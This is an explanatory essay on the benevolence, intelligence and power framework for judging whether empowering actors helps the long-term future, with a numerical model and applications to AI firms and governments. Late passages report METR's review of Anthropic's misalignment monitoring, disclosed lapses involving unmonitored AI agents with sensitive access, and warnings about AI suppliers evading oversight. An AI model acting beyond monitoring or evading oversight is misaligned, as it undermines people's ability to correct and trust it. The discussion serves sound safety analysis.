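# The benevolence, intelligence and power framework for judging interventions that empower actors

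## What is the benevolence, intelligence and power framework?

The benevolence, intelligence and power (BIP) framework is a method for judging actions that affect the world mainly through other people and institutions. The user estimates how an action would change the values, understanding and resources of those it affects, then uses those estimates to judge whether the action is likely to improve or damage the long-term future. Michael Aird and Justin Shovelain proposed it in *Improving the future by influencing actors' benevolence, intelligence, and power* (2020), for readers whose major goals include improving the long-term future.

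Suppose a donor is considering funding scholarships in biotechnology. Whether the money does good over the next century depends on who wins the scholarships, what they work on, and what other people do with their findings. Nobody can forecast all that with confidence, so a donor who waits for a reliable forecast will never act. But a donor who gives up on foresight altogether may as well pick at random. Aird and Shovelain instead use a proxy, something the donor can assess today that tends to go with good results later. Their proxy is the action's effect on the people and institutions it reaches.

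Their argument uses two terms, expected value and existential risk. Expected value is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a likely but modest gain. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another event that would permanently destroy humanity's potential. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* argues that the effects of many actions may fade over time, but an existential catastrophe could happen soon, would rule out any later recovery, and could be prevented by people acting together. Reducing this risk is therefore a near-term task, and its expected value increases with how much humanity could otherwise achieve.

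Aird and Shovelain discuss BIP alongside two older tools. People use importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) to compare problems by how much is at stake, how much a given amount of effort can change, and how few resources already go into them. Differential progress is the policy of speeding up developments that make the world safer relative to those that make it more dangerous. BIP is for a different step, such as estimating how good it would be if a certain senior official cared more about future generations. It doesn't help someone estimate how hard that official would be to persuade, and for that Aird and Shovelain refer the reader to tractability and neglectedness.

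They recommend the framework to people looking for ways to improve the long-term future, and to anyone about to do something large and unusual for other reasons, such as founding an organisation, changing career or giving away more than a thousand dollars. It can help with the details of a plan as well as the decision to go ahead. For instance, someone setting up a workshop for AI researchers might use it to decide whether to invite the whole field or only those who work on safety.

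### Where the framework came from

Aird and Shovelain published the post on 20 July 2020 on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism. *Effective altruism in depth* describes effective altruism as both a research field and a practical movement devoted to finding the best ways to do good. Aird and Shovelain wrote the post for Convergence Analysis, building on earlier work by Shovelain and an earlier draft by Sara Haxhia. Convergence Analysis began in 2017 as a research collaboration between Shovelain and David Kristoffersson on existential risk strategy, and is now a non-profit working on AI scenarios and governance.

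The post's first footnote credits several earlier ideas. The most similar is from a 2019 talk by Stefan Schubert, who was then studying the psychology of doing good at Oxford. Schubert described three obstacles to doing as much good as possible: people devote too little to others, use it ineffectively, and aim at the wrong moral goal. Schubert expressed each obstacle as a ratio and multiplied the three. In the talk's example, a person gives half of what they ideally should, works at a third of the best available effectiveness, and has a goal so far off that only a quarter of that effectiveness carries over to the correct goal. Their impact is then 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4, or 1/24 of what it could have been.

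Schubert called the formula a first stab and restricted it to a special case, the only one in which it is exact. Let r be the resources someone gives and R the amount they ideally would give. Let e be the effectiveness of their work towards their own goal, and c the effectiveness of the same work towards the correct goal. Let E and C be the highest effectiveness anyone could reach towards each of those goals, respectively. The product r/R × e/E × c/e equals rc/RE. The person's actual impact is rc and the greatest possible impact is RC, so the share of possible impact they achieve is rc/RC. The formula gives this share only if E equals C.

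BIP differs from this model in two ways. First, Aird and Shovelain treat the size of an actor's resources as a separate factor. Schubert's ratios leave it out because they compare people with their own potential, so a millionaire and a student have the same ratio if each gives half of what they should. Second, much of the BIP post is about harm. Schubert said that work towards a mistaken moral goal may have a negative effect on the correct one, but the talk's calculations only cover lost impact, since a product of three positive fractions can't be negative.

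Another model credited there, from the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building*, also uses multiplication. It treats a person's impact as the product of their resources, dedication and "realization", which is roughly how well they use what they give. The Centre, which supports the effective altruism movement, concluded that some people may have many orders of magnitude more impact than others. Aird and Shovelain match their terms to these only loosely. In their comparison, benevolence resembles parts of dedication and realization, while intelligence and power resemble parts of resources and realization.

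The footnote also cites about four minutes of a talk in which Jade Leung, who worked at the Center for the Governance of AI, presented a similar model. Aird and Shovelain had seen neither Leung's talk nor Schubert's when they developed their ideas, so several people seem to have developed similar models separately. This is only mild evidence that the three-way division is a natural one, because they all moved in the same small circle and had read many of the same things.

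The framework also draws on older work by the philosopher Nick Beckstead. *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (Beckstead, 2013) compares work on specific pivotal challenges with work that raises humanity's general capacity to handle future challenges. In Beckstead's best-known illustration, reproduced in the EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, a reader in the year 1500 comes across a telephone in a novel and wants people in the future to use such things well. Drafting telephone designs would be pointless, but becoming a teacher, or defending science against political and religious threats, would leave later generations better able to invent the telephone and use it. The philosopher Toby Ord disagreed, arguing that earlier centuries are a poor guide because most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the twentieth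 century, so targeted work can address specific risks. Ord added that broad work already receives tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted work.

BIP draws attention to who gains the extra capacity, which the telephone story leaves out. A teacher raises the abilities of whoever is in the classroom. Targeted work also empowers particular people. A programme against engineered pandemics, for example, trains its staff and gives them specific knowledge. The question is still relevant to recent proposals. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from a 2025 series, lists "Empowering responsible actors" among its measures, and most of the difficulty lies in deciding which actors are responsible.

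### Benevolence

An actor, in the framework, is a person, a group of any size, humanity as a whole, or an institution such as a company or a government. Benevolence is how well an actor's moral beliefs or values fit the goal of improving the expected value of the long-term future. This is narrower than kindness. Someone who is generous to friends and neighbours but gives no weight to people born two centuries from now is less benevolent, in this sense, than someone equally generous who does. Aird and Shovelain give a rough ranking, starting with the most benevolent:

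1. a person moved purely by impartial altruism, for whom welfare and suffering count the same whenever and wherever they occur
2. a person moved mostly by mostly impartial altruism
3. a typical person, who acts partly from self-interest and partly from common-sense altruism
4. an unusually mean or self-interested person
5. terrorists, dictators and actively sadistic people

Few readers will dispute the two ends of this list. Aird and Shovelain admit that finer comparisons are harder, because it is uncertain how much an actor ought to value happiness, reducing suffering or satisfying preferences. They suggest that taking this uncertainty seriously may itself be part of benevolence, since an actor who does so will put more effort into working out what to value. They also assume, without arguing for it, that the long-term future is the right focus. A reader who disagrees could put a different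 goal in the definition and keep the rest of the framework, but some actors would then rank differently.

Beliefs about matters of fact do not count towards benevolence. Aird and Shovelain imagine two people who sincerely want to benefit future generations. One supports reducing existential risk, and the other campaigns against nuclear power. If their motives are equally strong and sincere, they may be equally benevolent, even if the campaign does harm. They differ in the quality of their plans, which counts as intelligence in the framework. (Aird and Shovelain use opposition to nuclear power only to illustrate a bad plan, and say that readers who agree with that opposition can ignore the example and still accept the point.)

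### Intelligence and power

Intelligence covers the intellectual abilities and factual beliefs that help an actor make and carry out plans that serve its values. It includes knowledge of the world and the ability to solve problems, learn, forecast and coordinate with others, so it is much broader than what an IQ test measures. The nuclear campaigner may have received worse information about the risks, be less able to follow a technical argument, or question arguments less often. Any of these would count as a difference in intelligence.

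Intelligence affects detailed planning as well as the choice of cause. If two people both want to reduce existential risk, the more intelligent one is more likely to find out what the main risks are instead of fixating on asteroids, and to have some idea of how to start working on nuclear security. That person is also less likely to publicize every dangerous technology they think of.

Because the definition refers to the actor's own values, the same knowledge can add different amounts of intelligence to different actors. Findings about which global problems matter most are much more useful to someone who wants to help the world than to someone who wants to get rich. Intelligence in this sense is also not a sign of goodness. A dictator with an accurate picture of the world and a sound plan for staying in office is very intelligent by this definition.

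Power covers the non-intellectual abilities and resources that help an actor carry out its plans, such as wealth, political office, physical force and persuasiveness. Persuasiveness is a slightly awkward fit, since the ability to coordinate with others counts as intelligence and the two are hard to tell apart in, say, a good negotiator. How the framework classifies such cases matters little, and far less than its choice to separate intelligence from power, which Aird and Shovelain could have combined as "capability" because both make an actor more effective.

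The framework separates intelligence from power because intelligence is more likely to affect which plan an actor chooses, while power mostly affects how fast and how far the chosen plan goes. Better information may lead the nuclear campaigner to see the mistake and change course, whereas more money would probably lead to a larger campaign. The distinction is useful because of misguided actors like this one, who have good values but harmful plans.

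The distinction between intelligence and power is only a tendency, because intelligence also helps with execution. A campaigner who learns to organise better rallies has become more intelligent in the framework's sense without getting any closer to noticing the error. An actor can also sometimes turn power into intelligence. Aird and Shovelain's example is the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grant-making organisation, which can spend money on research analysts to improve its judgement about what to fund. A misguided actor could do the same, but only if it already suspected that its judgement needed improving.

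An analogy shows how the three factors work together. You lead a group of people on an island, and all that matters is that the group reaches a lush forest and avoids a pit of lava. If you lack benevolence, you may not care where the group ends up, or may even want it in the lava. If you are benevolent but lack intelligence, you may mistake the way to the forest and lead everyone into the pit. If you have benevolence and intelligence but no power, you know the right path but lack the charisma to persuade people to follow it, and the food and stamina for the walk. This powerless leader fails without doing damage, whereas extra charisma would make a leader who has mistaken the lava for the forest more dangerous to the group. Aird and Shovelain draw nine implications from the framework, several of which concern cases like this one, where making an actor smarter or stronger does harm.

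### The limits its authors set

Aird and Shovelain describe the three factors as somewhat fuzzy and overlapping. Each has several distinct parts, and a change in one factor can affect another. For example, an actor who becomes more benevolent and intelligent may gain prestige, which brings influence over other people, a form of power. Anyone estimating the effect of an action therefore has to consider the other factors as well as the one it targets.

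A group's benevolence, intelligence and power can't be determined by adding up or averaging those of its members. A company's main goals, for example, may differ from those of every one of its directors and employees. Aird and Shovelain note that all three traits may be harder to assess and influence in a group than in an individual. They offer no procedure for overcoming this difficulty, which is a serious limitation for a framework that counts governments and companies as actors.

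The framework also works best for actions whose effects depend on what other people do. It is better suited to judging a blog post that changes what biotechnology researchers work on than the design of a vaccine platform, a reusable base for developing new vaccines quickly. Aird and Shovelain think this is a minor limitation, since most attempts to improve the long-term future work through other people. They add that one could stretch the framework to fit the vaccine case by treating the platform as lowering the intelligence and power people need to contain a biological threat and raising what they would need to create one. But it is hard to see what this adds to saying that vaccines protect people from disease.

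BIP is also not meant to be a complete guide to decisions. Even if it favours one action over another in the abstract, a person's skills may make the other action the better choice for them.

Finally, Aird and Shovelain caution that the framework is meant to help set priorities and avoid harm, not to judge anyone's worth. They quote the Centre for Effective Altruism's comment on its own three-factor model that what a person can offer often depends on luck and circumstance, and that people who care equally can have very different impacts. The Centre called this uncomfortable because it goes against egalitarian norms that it values. BIP is more uncomfortable still, because it also requires a grant-maker to assess people's values, which are harder to attribute to luck and circumstance than their wealth or education.

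## When can making an actor smarter or more powerful do harm?

Making an actor smarter does harm when its aims are so bad that the world is better off if its plans fail. Making an actor more powerful does harm in that case too, and when a well-meaning actor has a bad plan. Aird and Shovelain include these warnings among nine implications, three each for benevolence, intelligence and power, which they offer as rules of thumb.

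### Raising benevolence

Making an actor more benevolent is typically valuable. It will very rarely make the future worse, even if the actor has little intelligence or power, and it is more valuable if the actor has a lot of either. Ways to do this include building the effective altruism movement, funding research in moral philosophy or moral psychology, and writing materials that help people think through the arguments for different ethical views.

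A bioengineering student or a senior civil servant who comes to care about everyone's welfare can do more about it than someone with less intelligence and power. Aird and Shovelain take this as a reason to aim some movement-building at talented graduate students and successful professionals, though they note that this could make the movement more elitist or make it look that way. They also acknowledge a debate about whether moral advocacy achieves much, since rival advocates may partly cancel out each other's efforts.

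### Raising intelligence

Raising an actor's intelligence is often valuable because it can improve a good plan or correct a misguided one. Scholarships, training in clear reasoning and introductory materials on AI or biotechnology could all do this.

Making an actor more intelligent may do harm if its benevolence is below some threshold, because it gets better at pursuing bad goals. The clearest example is helping terrorists, authoritarians or certain militaries understand biotechnology. A more speculative one is funding scholarships for AI researchers in general, which might be harmful if faster AI development increases existential risk. Aird and Shovelain also think it may be bad to inform "somewhat nationalistic or short-sighted policymakers" about emerging technologies. That would put the threshold quite high, since many ordinary politicians fit the description.

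They don't say exactly where the threshold is, but expect it to vary with the kind of knowledge. For example, it may be safe to teach a purely self-interested dictator about global priorities research (the study of which world problems matter most), but not about biotechnology.

Extra intelligence is worth more in a more benevolent actor. The actor's power makes it more valuable if their benevolence is above the threshold, and more harmful if it is below. A scholarship fund might therefore favour applicants whose cover letters or past activities show concern for others, and be especially careful with a rich or well-connected group whose goals look harmful.

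*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, by Althaus and Baumann, provides some support for the threshold. It covers people with strongly Machiavellian, narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits. Althaus and Baumann argue that the most dangerous of these people have the intelligence, charisma and self-control to avoid detection. A common checklist for psychopathy covers both callous traits, such as cruelty and lack of guilt, and impulsive ones. They think someone who scores high only on the callous traits is probably more dangerous than someone who scores high on both. They also conclude that if genetic enhancement produced extremely intelligent sadists, the risks would outweigh any plausible benefit. The evidence about psychopaths who avoid detection is thin, because most studies of psychopaths use prison inmates.

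### Raising power

Making an actor more powerful is only sometimes valuable. It helps if the actor already has good plans. Ways to increase power include helping someone find a well-paid job, giving tips on public speaking, introducing people to useful contacts, and boosting economic growth, which empowers many actors at once.

The threshold above which more power does good depends on both benevolence and intelligence, because money or office does not correct a mistaken plan. Aird and Shovelain compare two policymakers who both want to benefit all countries and generations. One understands the arguments for reducing risks from emerging technologies, and the other believes the way to help is to speed up technological progress as much as possible. Although they share the same values, helping the first gain office may be good and helping the second may be bad.

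The size of the effect of extra power, like that of extra intelligence, depends on the actor's other traits. Extra power is more valuable when the actor is more benevolent. According to the last of the nine implications, more intelligence makes extra power more valuable above the threshold and more harmful below it. For grant-makers, this means favouring applicants who want to improve the long-term future, know their subject and can spot the risks of their own project, such as publishing information that others could misuse.

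### The two graphs

Aird and Shovelain illustrate these ideas with two graphs, where arrows show which changes would be beneficial and longer arrows mean bigger benefits. The first graph has benevolence on the horizontal axis and intelligence on the vertical axis. No arrow points left, because losing benevolence is never an improvement. Arrows on the left side of the graph point down, since an actor with bad values would do less damage if it were less intelligent, and arrows on the right side point up. The arrows are longer near the top because an actor's values matter more when it is more intelligent.

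The second graph has power on the vertical axis and a "combination of benevolence and intelligence" on the horizontal axis. Apart from the labels, it is identical to the first. Aird and Shovelain don't define this combination, and they warn readers not to take the exact positions or numbers literally.

### A numerical model

They give no formula either, but a simple one can reproduce both graphs and test the nine implications against each other. The one below is purely an illustration, with arbitrary numbers. Let P be the actor's power and b the worth of its aims, from −1 for the worst to 1 for the best. Let i be the chance that its plan is sound, from 0 to 1. A sound plan achieves the actor's aims, while a botched plan does an amount of harm h, whatever the aims were. The expected value of what the actor does is then:

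V = P × (b·i − h·(1 − i))

Suppose h is 0.5 and P is 1. The table shows what happens to three actors when the chance of a sound plan rises from 0.3 to 0.6.

| Actor | b | V at i = 0.3 | V at i = 0.6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misguided, with good aims | 0.8 | −0.11 | 0.28 | +0.39 |
| Mildly harmful aims | −0.2 | −0.41 | −0.32 | +0.09 |
| Hostile | −0.8 | −0.59 | −0.68 | −0.09 |

Better judgement turns the misguided actor from a small danger into a benefit, but makes the hostile actor more harmful. Surprisingly, the actor with mildly harmful aims does less damage when it is smarter, because it blunders less, and each blunder does more harm (0.5) than each success (0.2). Doubling P doubles every value of V in the table, whether good or bad.

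The bracket in the formula equals i·(b + h) − h, so raising i increases V only if b + h is positive. The threshold for intelligence is therefore b = −h, which is −0.5 here. So making an actor smarter helps as long as its success would be less bad than its failure.

Power multiplies the whole bracket, so extra power helps only if the bracket is positive. That requires b to be above h(1 − i)/i. With h = 0.5, the threshold is 0.33 at i = 0.6, so the actor needs clearly good aims. At i = 0.3 it is 1.17, which no actor can meet because b can't exceed 1. Extra power isn't safe even for an actor with perfect values whenever i, the chance of a sound plan, is below one in three.

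The formula also shows why the same picture works for both graphs: in each, the quantity on the vertical axis multiplies the distance from a threshold on the horizontal axis. If power is fixed, V rises and falls with i × (b + h). If power varies, V is P multiplied by the bracket, which is one way to define the missing "combination".

Most of the implications hold in this model. More benevolence never lowers V, and each unit adds P × i, so benevolence is worth more in a smarter or more powerful actor. Extra intelligence is worth more when the actor's aims are better, and power magnifies its effect, whether good or bad. Above the power threshold, intelligence makes extra power more valuable.

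The exception is the claim that, below the power threshold, extra power does more harm the more intelligent the actor is. For the misguided actor, the harm from each added unit of power falls from 0.11 at i = 0.3 to 0.045 at i = 0.35, because the actor blunders less often even though it is still below the threshold. For the hostile actor the claim is true, as the harm rises from 0.59 at i = 0.3 to 0.68 at i = 0.6. Aird and Shovelain illustrate the claim with a group that "might have harmful goals", and it would be safer to limit the claim to such cases.

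Skill at carrying out plans, such as the nuclear campaigner's skill at organising rallies, works just like power in the model. If intelligence means this kind of skill, raising it in a misguided actor does harm even though the actor's values are good, because each extra donation does more damage. The threshold for intelligence then has to include judgement as well as benevolence. Anyone planning a training programme should therefore ask whether it will change what people decide to do or only make them better at doing it.

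The results also depend on h. If botched plans did little harm, say h = 0.1, the intelligence threshold would rise to −0.1 and the actor with mildly harmful aims would fall below it. Making that actor smarter would then lower V from −0.13 to −0.16. A low h may be more realistic for some bad actors, such as a terrorist cell whose failed plots hurt nobody.

Some knowledge adds power as well as judgement, which helps explain why the threshold varies with the subject. Suppose the actor with mildly harmful aims learns biotechnology, which raises its i from 0.3 to 0.6 and its P from 1 to 1.5. The gain in judgement alone would raise V from −0.41 to −0.32, but with the added power V falls to −0.48.

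Knowledge can also spread beyond the people it was meant for. Halffull, a commenter on the post, suggested asking how likely an idea is to pass from a benevolent actor to a malevolent one, and Aird agreed that ideas that spread easily are harder to target and therefore riskier. In the model, publishing something that only improves judgement does net good unless hostile actors outnumber misguided ones by more than four to one. If it also raises everyone's power by 50%, that threshold falls to about 1.2 to one.

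### Ranking the three gains

Aird and Shovelain conclude that improving benevolence may be the most "robustly or substantially valuable" of the three, followed by intelligence and then power, if all are equally tractable. An actor doesn't have to be improved in that order, because the thresholds concern the level it has reached, however it got there. An actor already above them can benefit from more intelligence or power straight away. Teaching a well-meaning but misguided campaigner to weigh evidence is also worthwhile without first improving the campaigner's values.

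The most robust improvement can also differ from the most substantial one. In the model, raising benevolence is the most robust because it never lowers V. But for the misguided actor at i = 0.3, better judgement brings the biggest improvement. Raising i by 0.1 adds 0.13 to V, while raising b by 0.1 adds only 0.03. Even raising b by 0.2, to allow for its scale being twice as long, adds only 0.06.

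The assumption of equal tractability matters too. Marisa Jurczyk, another commenter, suspected that benevolence might be the hardest of the three to raise. Aird replied that raising benevolence should be compared only with the gains in intelligence and power that do good, which may be hard to achieve because they may require picking out particular actors or kinds of knowledge. Differences within each factor are probably also large. Aird guessed that it's easier to teach someone specific facts about existential risks than to improve their general critical thinking, and thought that far more people already work on making others empathetic than on making them care about the distant future. Nobody in the discussion had data on these questions.

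Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher whose ideas Aird later described as somewhat similar to BIP, would like people to become virtuous before they become strategic. Strategic people look for work in which their actions have larger effects, for better or worse, so someone who becomes more strategic without becoming more virtuous can do much more harm in expectation. For Cotton-Barratt, being virtuous largely means following ordinary moral rules, such as not misleading others. These rules help prevent indirect harms that someone bent on doing the most good can easily overlook. Aird added that a more intelligent actor may also pursue a harmful plan more effectively without moving to a different field.

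The order in which an actor gains intelligence and power matters if the second step is slow or might never happen, as when an official who has just won office no longer has time for training. Suppose a funder plans to train the misguided actor, raising i from 0.3 to 0.6, and to double its power. V ends at 0.56 in either order, but between the two steps it is 0.28 if the training comes first and −0.22 if the power comes first.

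### When more benevolence backfires

Aird, in a comment on Cotton-Barratt's work, also described how more altruism could do harm. People who become more altruistic without becoming more truth-seeking or self-aware might have blundered in any field. But their new altruism makes them more likely to work where the stakes are high, or to look like representatives of an important movement, so the same blunders do more harm. Cotton-Barratt agreed that this could happen, but still expected people to do more useful work, on average, as they became more altruistic, truth-seeking and self-aware. He thought it unclear how common the exceptions were.

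Suppose the misguided actor's b rises from 0.8 to 0.9 while i stays at 0.3. If P stays at 1, V improves from −0.11 to −0.08. But if new zeal leads the actor to work longer hours, recruit friends and give away savings, P might rise to 1.5, and V would then fall to −0.12. Any rise in power of more than about 38% would outweigh the improvement in values.

This doesn't strictly refute the claim that more benevolence very rarely does harm, because the extra power did the damage. But someone running a programme to make people more altruistic is responsible for both effects. Power can also affect benevolence. EdoArad, a commenter, suggested that economic growth has made people less violent, in which case more power would have led to more benevolence. Empowering an actor just below the power threshold could then do good instead of harm. With b at 0.3 and i at 0.6, doubling P moves V from −0.02 to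 −0.04, but if greater wealth also raises b to 0.4, V becomes 0.08.

Althaus and Baumann warn that too much trust can make people naive and easier to exploit. Trust isn't the same as benevolence in the framework's sense, but a programme that promotes kindness may well increase both. Other people can use a trusting donor's money for their own aims.

How rare such cases are depends mostly on how many well-meaning people have poor judgement. Althaus and Baumann attribute many of the world's biggest problems mainly to incompetence, irrationality, indifference and coordination failures rather than malice. If they are right, poor judgement is common, and "very rarely" looks too confident for programmes that inspire people to act as well as to care. The concern is much weaker for people with sound judgement. At i = 0.6, the same rise in b and P raises V from 0.28 to 0.51.

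## How does the framework judge help given to AI companies and governments?

Someone using BIP would usually try to improve an AI company's or government's goals and understanding before adding to its money, computing power or authority. But Aird and Shovelain mostly discuss broad groups, such as AI researchers who might receive scholarships or policymakers who might receive briefings. They suggest that if faster AI development increases existential risk, it could be harmful to give the general public introductory materials on AI or to help AI start-ups in general gain wealth and political influence.

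Luke Muehlhauser, who led grant-making on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, spent hundreds of hours discussing strategy with other experienced people in the field and found very little agreement on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. A workshop for safety researchers is an easier choice than one for the whole AI field, partly because its value depends less on the answer.

### Adapting the framework to institutions

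Juan Gil and Lizka Vaintrob later applied similar ideas to institutions in two pieces they wrote as interns at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Aird gave feedback on both, so their agreement with BIP isn't independent support for it.

Gil applied BIP to "global agents", such as a world government, the UN, a dominant state or a powerful multinational company. Gil renamed intelligence "competence", which more obviously covers an institution's internal coordination. Gil also added two factors, stability and scope. Stability is how likely the agent is to keep its values and capabilities. Scope is how much of civilisation the agent controls, and how completely.

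Gil warns that strengthening even a benevolent government may be bad if its values could easily change, for example when a few leaders make all the decisions and nobody knows who will succeed them. Suppose such a government wants a surveillance system that its successor will inherit. The system would do 5 units of good if the present leaders used it and 20 units of harm if an authoritarian successor did. If only one of them will ever use it, building the system does harm in expectation when the chance that the user is the authoritarian exceeds one in five.

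Gil thinks that making an agent with bad values less stable, or limiting its scope, may help. Gil imagines an agent whose rule produces nothing of moral value. If that agent controlled 95% of civilisation and a benevolent agent controlled the rest, the future would still be far better than if the first agent controlled everything. Protecting a few holdouts can therefore be worthwhile even when nobody can reform or defeat the dominant power.

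Vaintrob wrote about improving institutional decision-making, an established cause in effective altruism. Some of its supporters develop better tools, such as forecasting methods, for any institution that wants them. Vaintrob calls this approach value-neutral and doubts that it does good overall, because an institution's benefit to the world is roughly a product:

Benefit = value-alignment × decision quality × other factors

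Value-alignment, which the framework considers alongside factors such as power, is how well the institution's aims fit the public good, judged by its actions rather than its mission statement. If a company wants only to open giant factory farms, its alignment is negative and better decisions make it more harmful. Vaintrob therefore recommends helping institutions whose aims are already good, or choosing help that improves both aims and decisions. This approach could put people off. When the Effective Institutions Project proposed a definition of the field that included alignment with effective altruism, most of the 43 people who commented disliked that part, often because they thought outsiders might find it suspicious.

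Well-meaning institutions that blunder score better under the formula than under BIP. If their decision quality is low but still positive, the product stays positive and giving them more power still does good. The product turns negative only if their decision quality is negative, which means that they work against their own aims. Vaintrob guesses that such institutions are rare, have little impact or don't last long, but admits that this could be very wrong. The guess is risky for AI companies and governments, because their mistakes can affect millions of people.

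Ian David Moss, who wrote or co-wrote several of the pieces Vaintrob cited, replied that well-meaning institutions may adopt good tools first, even if anyone can use them, because tools spread through professional networks. Moss thought this was happening with the forecasting platform Metaculus. Vaintrob knew of harmful institutions that were efficient and quick to adopt technology, and of benign ones that were slow, but called Moss's argument a really good point. Neither had data on who adopts such tools. The argument is weaker for AI models because companies market them to almost everyone.

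Moss also objected that what an institution can do depends only partly on the quality of its decisions. Denmark's government may make better decisions on average than the US government, but US decisions matter more. A funder who chooses institutions only for their good values may end up helping ones with little influence.

### Applying the framework step by step

Aird and Shovelain offer rules of thumb and leave the order of work to the reader. With Gil's and Vaintrob's additions, a funder could proceed as follows:

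1. Name the actor. A grant to a company's safety team may affect the team, the board and the shareholders differently.
2. Judge the actor's benevolence, intelligence and power from evidence. What it did when the right choice was expensive counts for more than what it promises.
3. Decide which factor the help would change, and by roughly how much. Include side effects such as prestige, and ask whether the change would survive new leadership.
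4. Trace the effects on rivals, who may copy a safety method or speed up to keep pace.
5. Compare the result with other uses of the same money or time, taking tractability into account.

No published work appears to have used BIP to assess a named AI company. The two applications below are illustrations, and Aird and Shovelain might not agree with them.

### Backing a careful AI company

Suppose someone is deciding whether to invest in or work for an AI company that says it puts safety first. Its founders may be sincere, but the company also has investors to satisfy and competitors to keep up with. EdoArad, commenting on the BIP post, suggested counting incentives as part of an actor's benevolence, since they may be stronger than morality, especially in large organisations. Aird agreed, reasoning that if an actor follows incentives, following them is in effect one of its values. But Aird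 conceded that this was "not a super clean fit", and that the framework might work better if it made an actor's incentives and the strength of their influence explicit.

Gil treats some incentives as a matter of competence, such as those of a department whose targets have little to do with the success of the whole company. It is also useful to treat some incentives as part of a company's values. If a company releases a model too early because its owners want the revenue, its effective values are worse than its stated ones. If it does so because managers' bonuses depend on launch dates, against the wishes of everyone at the top, it is failing to carry out its own values. A new bonus scheme would fix only the second problem. An investor could therefore ask who can remove the board, whether safety staff can delay a launch, and whether the company has ever given up substantial revenue for safety.

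For an AI company, intelligence includes knowing how dangerous its own models are. Anthropic, a leading AI company, publishes reports on the risks from its models, and METR, which evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of these reports. METR (2026) examined the February 2026 report's argument about catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development. METR then published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

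In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples omitted from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

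These findings matter to an investor because the investment would pay for more computing power and staff. Those lead to more capable models, which weakens METR's main reason for thinking the risk was low. Unless the company gets better at detecting and containing danger at least as fast as its models improve, extra power could make it more dangerous even if its values are excellent. It would then be a misguided actor in the framework's sense.

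Anthropic's openness about its mistakes counts in its favour. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi discusses several problems that the company disclosed in August 2026, including training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. These are serious lapses, but outsiders can help correct them only if they know about them, and ranking companies by their published mistakes would favour the most secretive one.

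The main argument for backing the more careful company is that somebody will make the crucial decisions about advanced AI, and some people would make them much better than others. In the Forethought essay that proposes empowering responsible actors, William MacAskill wants the people in charge to be cooperative, humble, competent and uninterested in power for themselves. Good decision-makers would help with many problems at once, which MacAskill thinks is especially valuable if the value of the future is the product of how well humanity handles each problem.

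Suppose, for example, that a good future requires two decisions to go right, and each has even odds. If different people make them independently, the chance that both go right is one in four. If one person makes both, and will get both right if they are wise and both wrong otherwise, the chance is one in two. Even if that person had only a 40% chance of being wise, both decisions would be more likely to go right than if different people made them.

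This result assumes that the worst outcome is worth nothing. If two wrong decisions instead did as much harm as two right ones do good, and one of each cancelled out, a single decision-maker with even odds of being wise would be no better than two. With a 40% chance of being wise, a single decision-maker would be worse. MacAskill warns that a single company developing superintelligence without extensive checks would greatly increase the chance of an autocratic future.

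MacAskill also gives reasons to be wary of choosing particular actors to empower. People who try to get more influence for their own values are likely to meet resistance from everyone who would lose out. They may also misjudge which actors are responsible, and should be particularly suspicious if they conclude that they themselves are. MacAskill prefers systems that spread power widely and ways of gaining influence that tend to reward being right, such as public argument.

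A safety researcher who works for the company mostly adds intelligence and can leave if the company's values get worse, while the computing power that an investor paid for stays behind. MacAskill thinks machine learning researchers have major influence through their choice of employer, but expects them to lose most of it once AI automates their research. Researchers may therefore not have long to use this influence. Their work could also help the company compete, so they should ask whether it will improve the company's safety decisions or mainly help it sell more.

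Outside audits could help without requiring anyone to choose the best company. In December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, they also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each company aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. A good audit adds knowledge and accountability but little power, and because all six companies agreed to audits, none gains an obvious lead.

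However, the news site Semafor described the accord as "nonbinding", according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). An auditor also has some reason to please the company that hired it. The auditor's access matters too, since unpublished examples changed METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring. A company that passes a weak audit could gain public trust, which is a form of power, without learning anything about its models. On this evidence, paying for independent testing, or joining a company to improve its safety work, is easier to justify than giving a company money to spend as it likes.

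### Briefing a government or supplying it with AI

Briefing officials about AI mainly raises their intelligence, so whether it does good depends first on their values. Muehlhauser found that people in the field disagreed even about goals such as "make government generically smarter about AI policy". Some thought this could do harm, and others thought it wouldn't make much difference.

A commenter replied to Muehlhauser that being smart isn't enough, because officials also need good incentives and room to act. The commenter often checks for all three using COM-B, which explains behaviour by capability, opportunity and motivation. People working on governance reform in international development also use it. The three parts roughly match intelligence, power and benevolence, if benevolence includes incentives. An official who learns that an AI model is dangerous can do little about it if the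 minister only rewards speed, or if the law gives the official no authority over the company. So a briefing is most useful to people who already have the authority and a reason to act on it.

Supplying a government with AI systems can improve its understanding, but it also increases its power. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) argues that the US government needs AI to respond to fast-moving threats and to oversee companies that already use it. Waiting could also lead agencies to adopt AI during a crisis, with less time for testing. But Vaintrob warns that AI companies could use their position as suppliers to evade oversight, that automated military processes could escalate conflicts, and that other countries might see American adoption as a threat and speed up their own.

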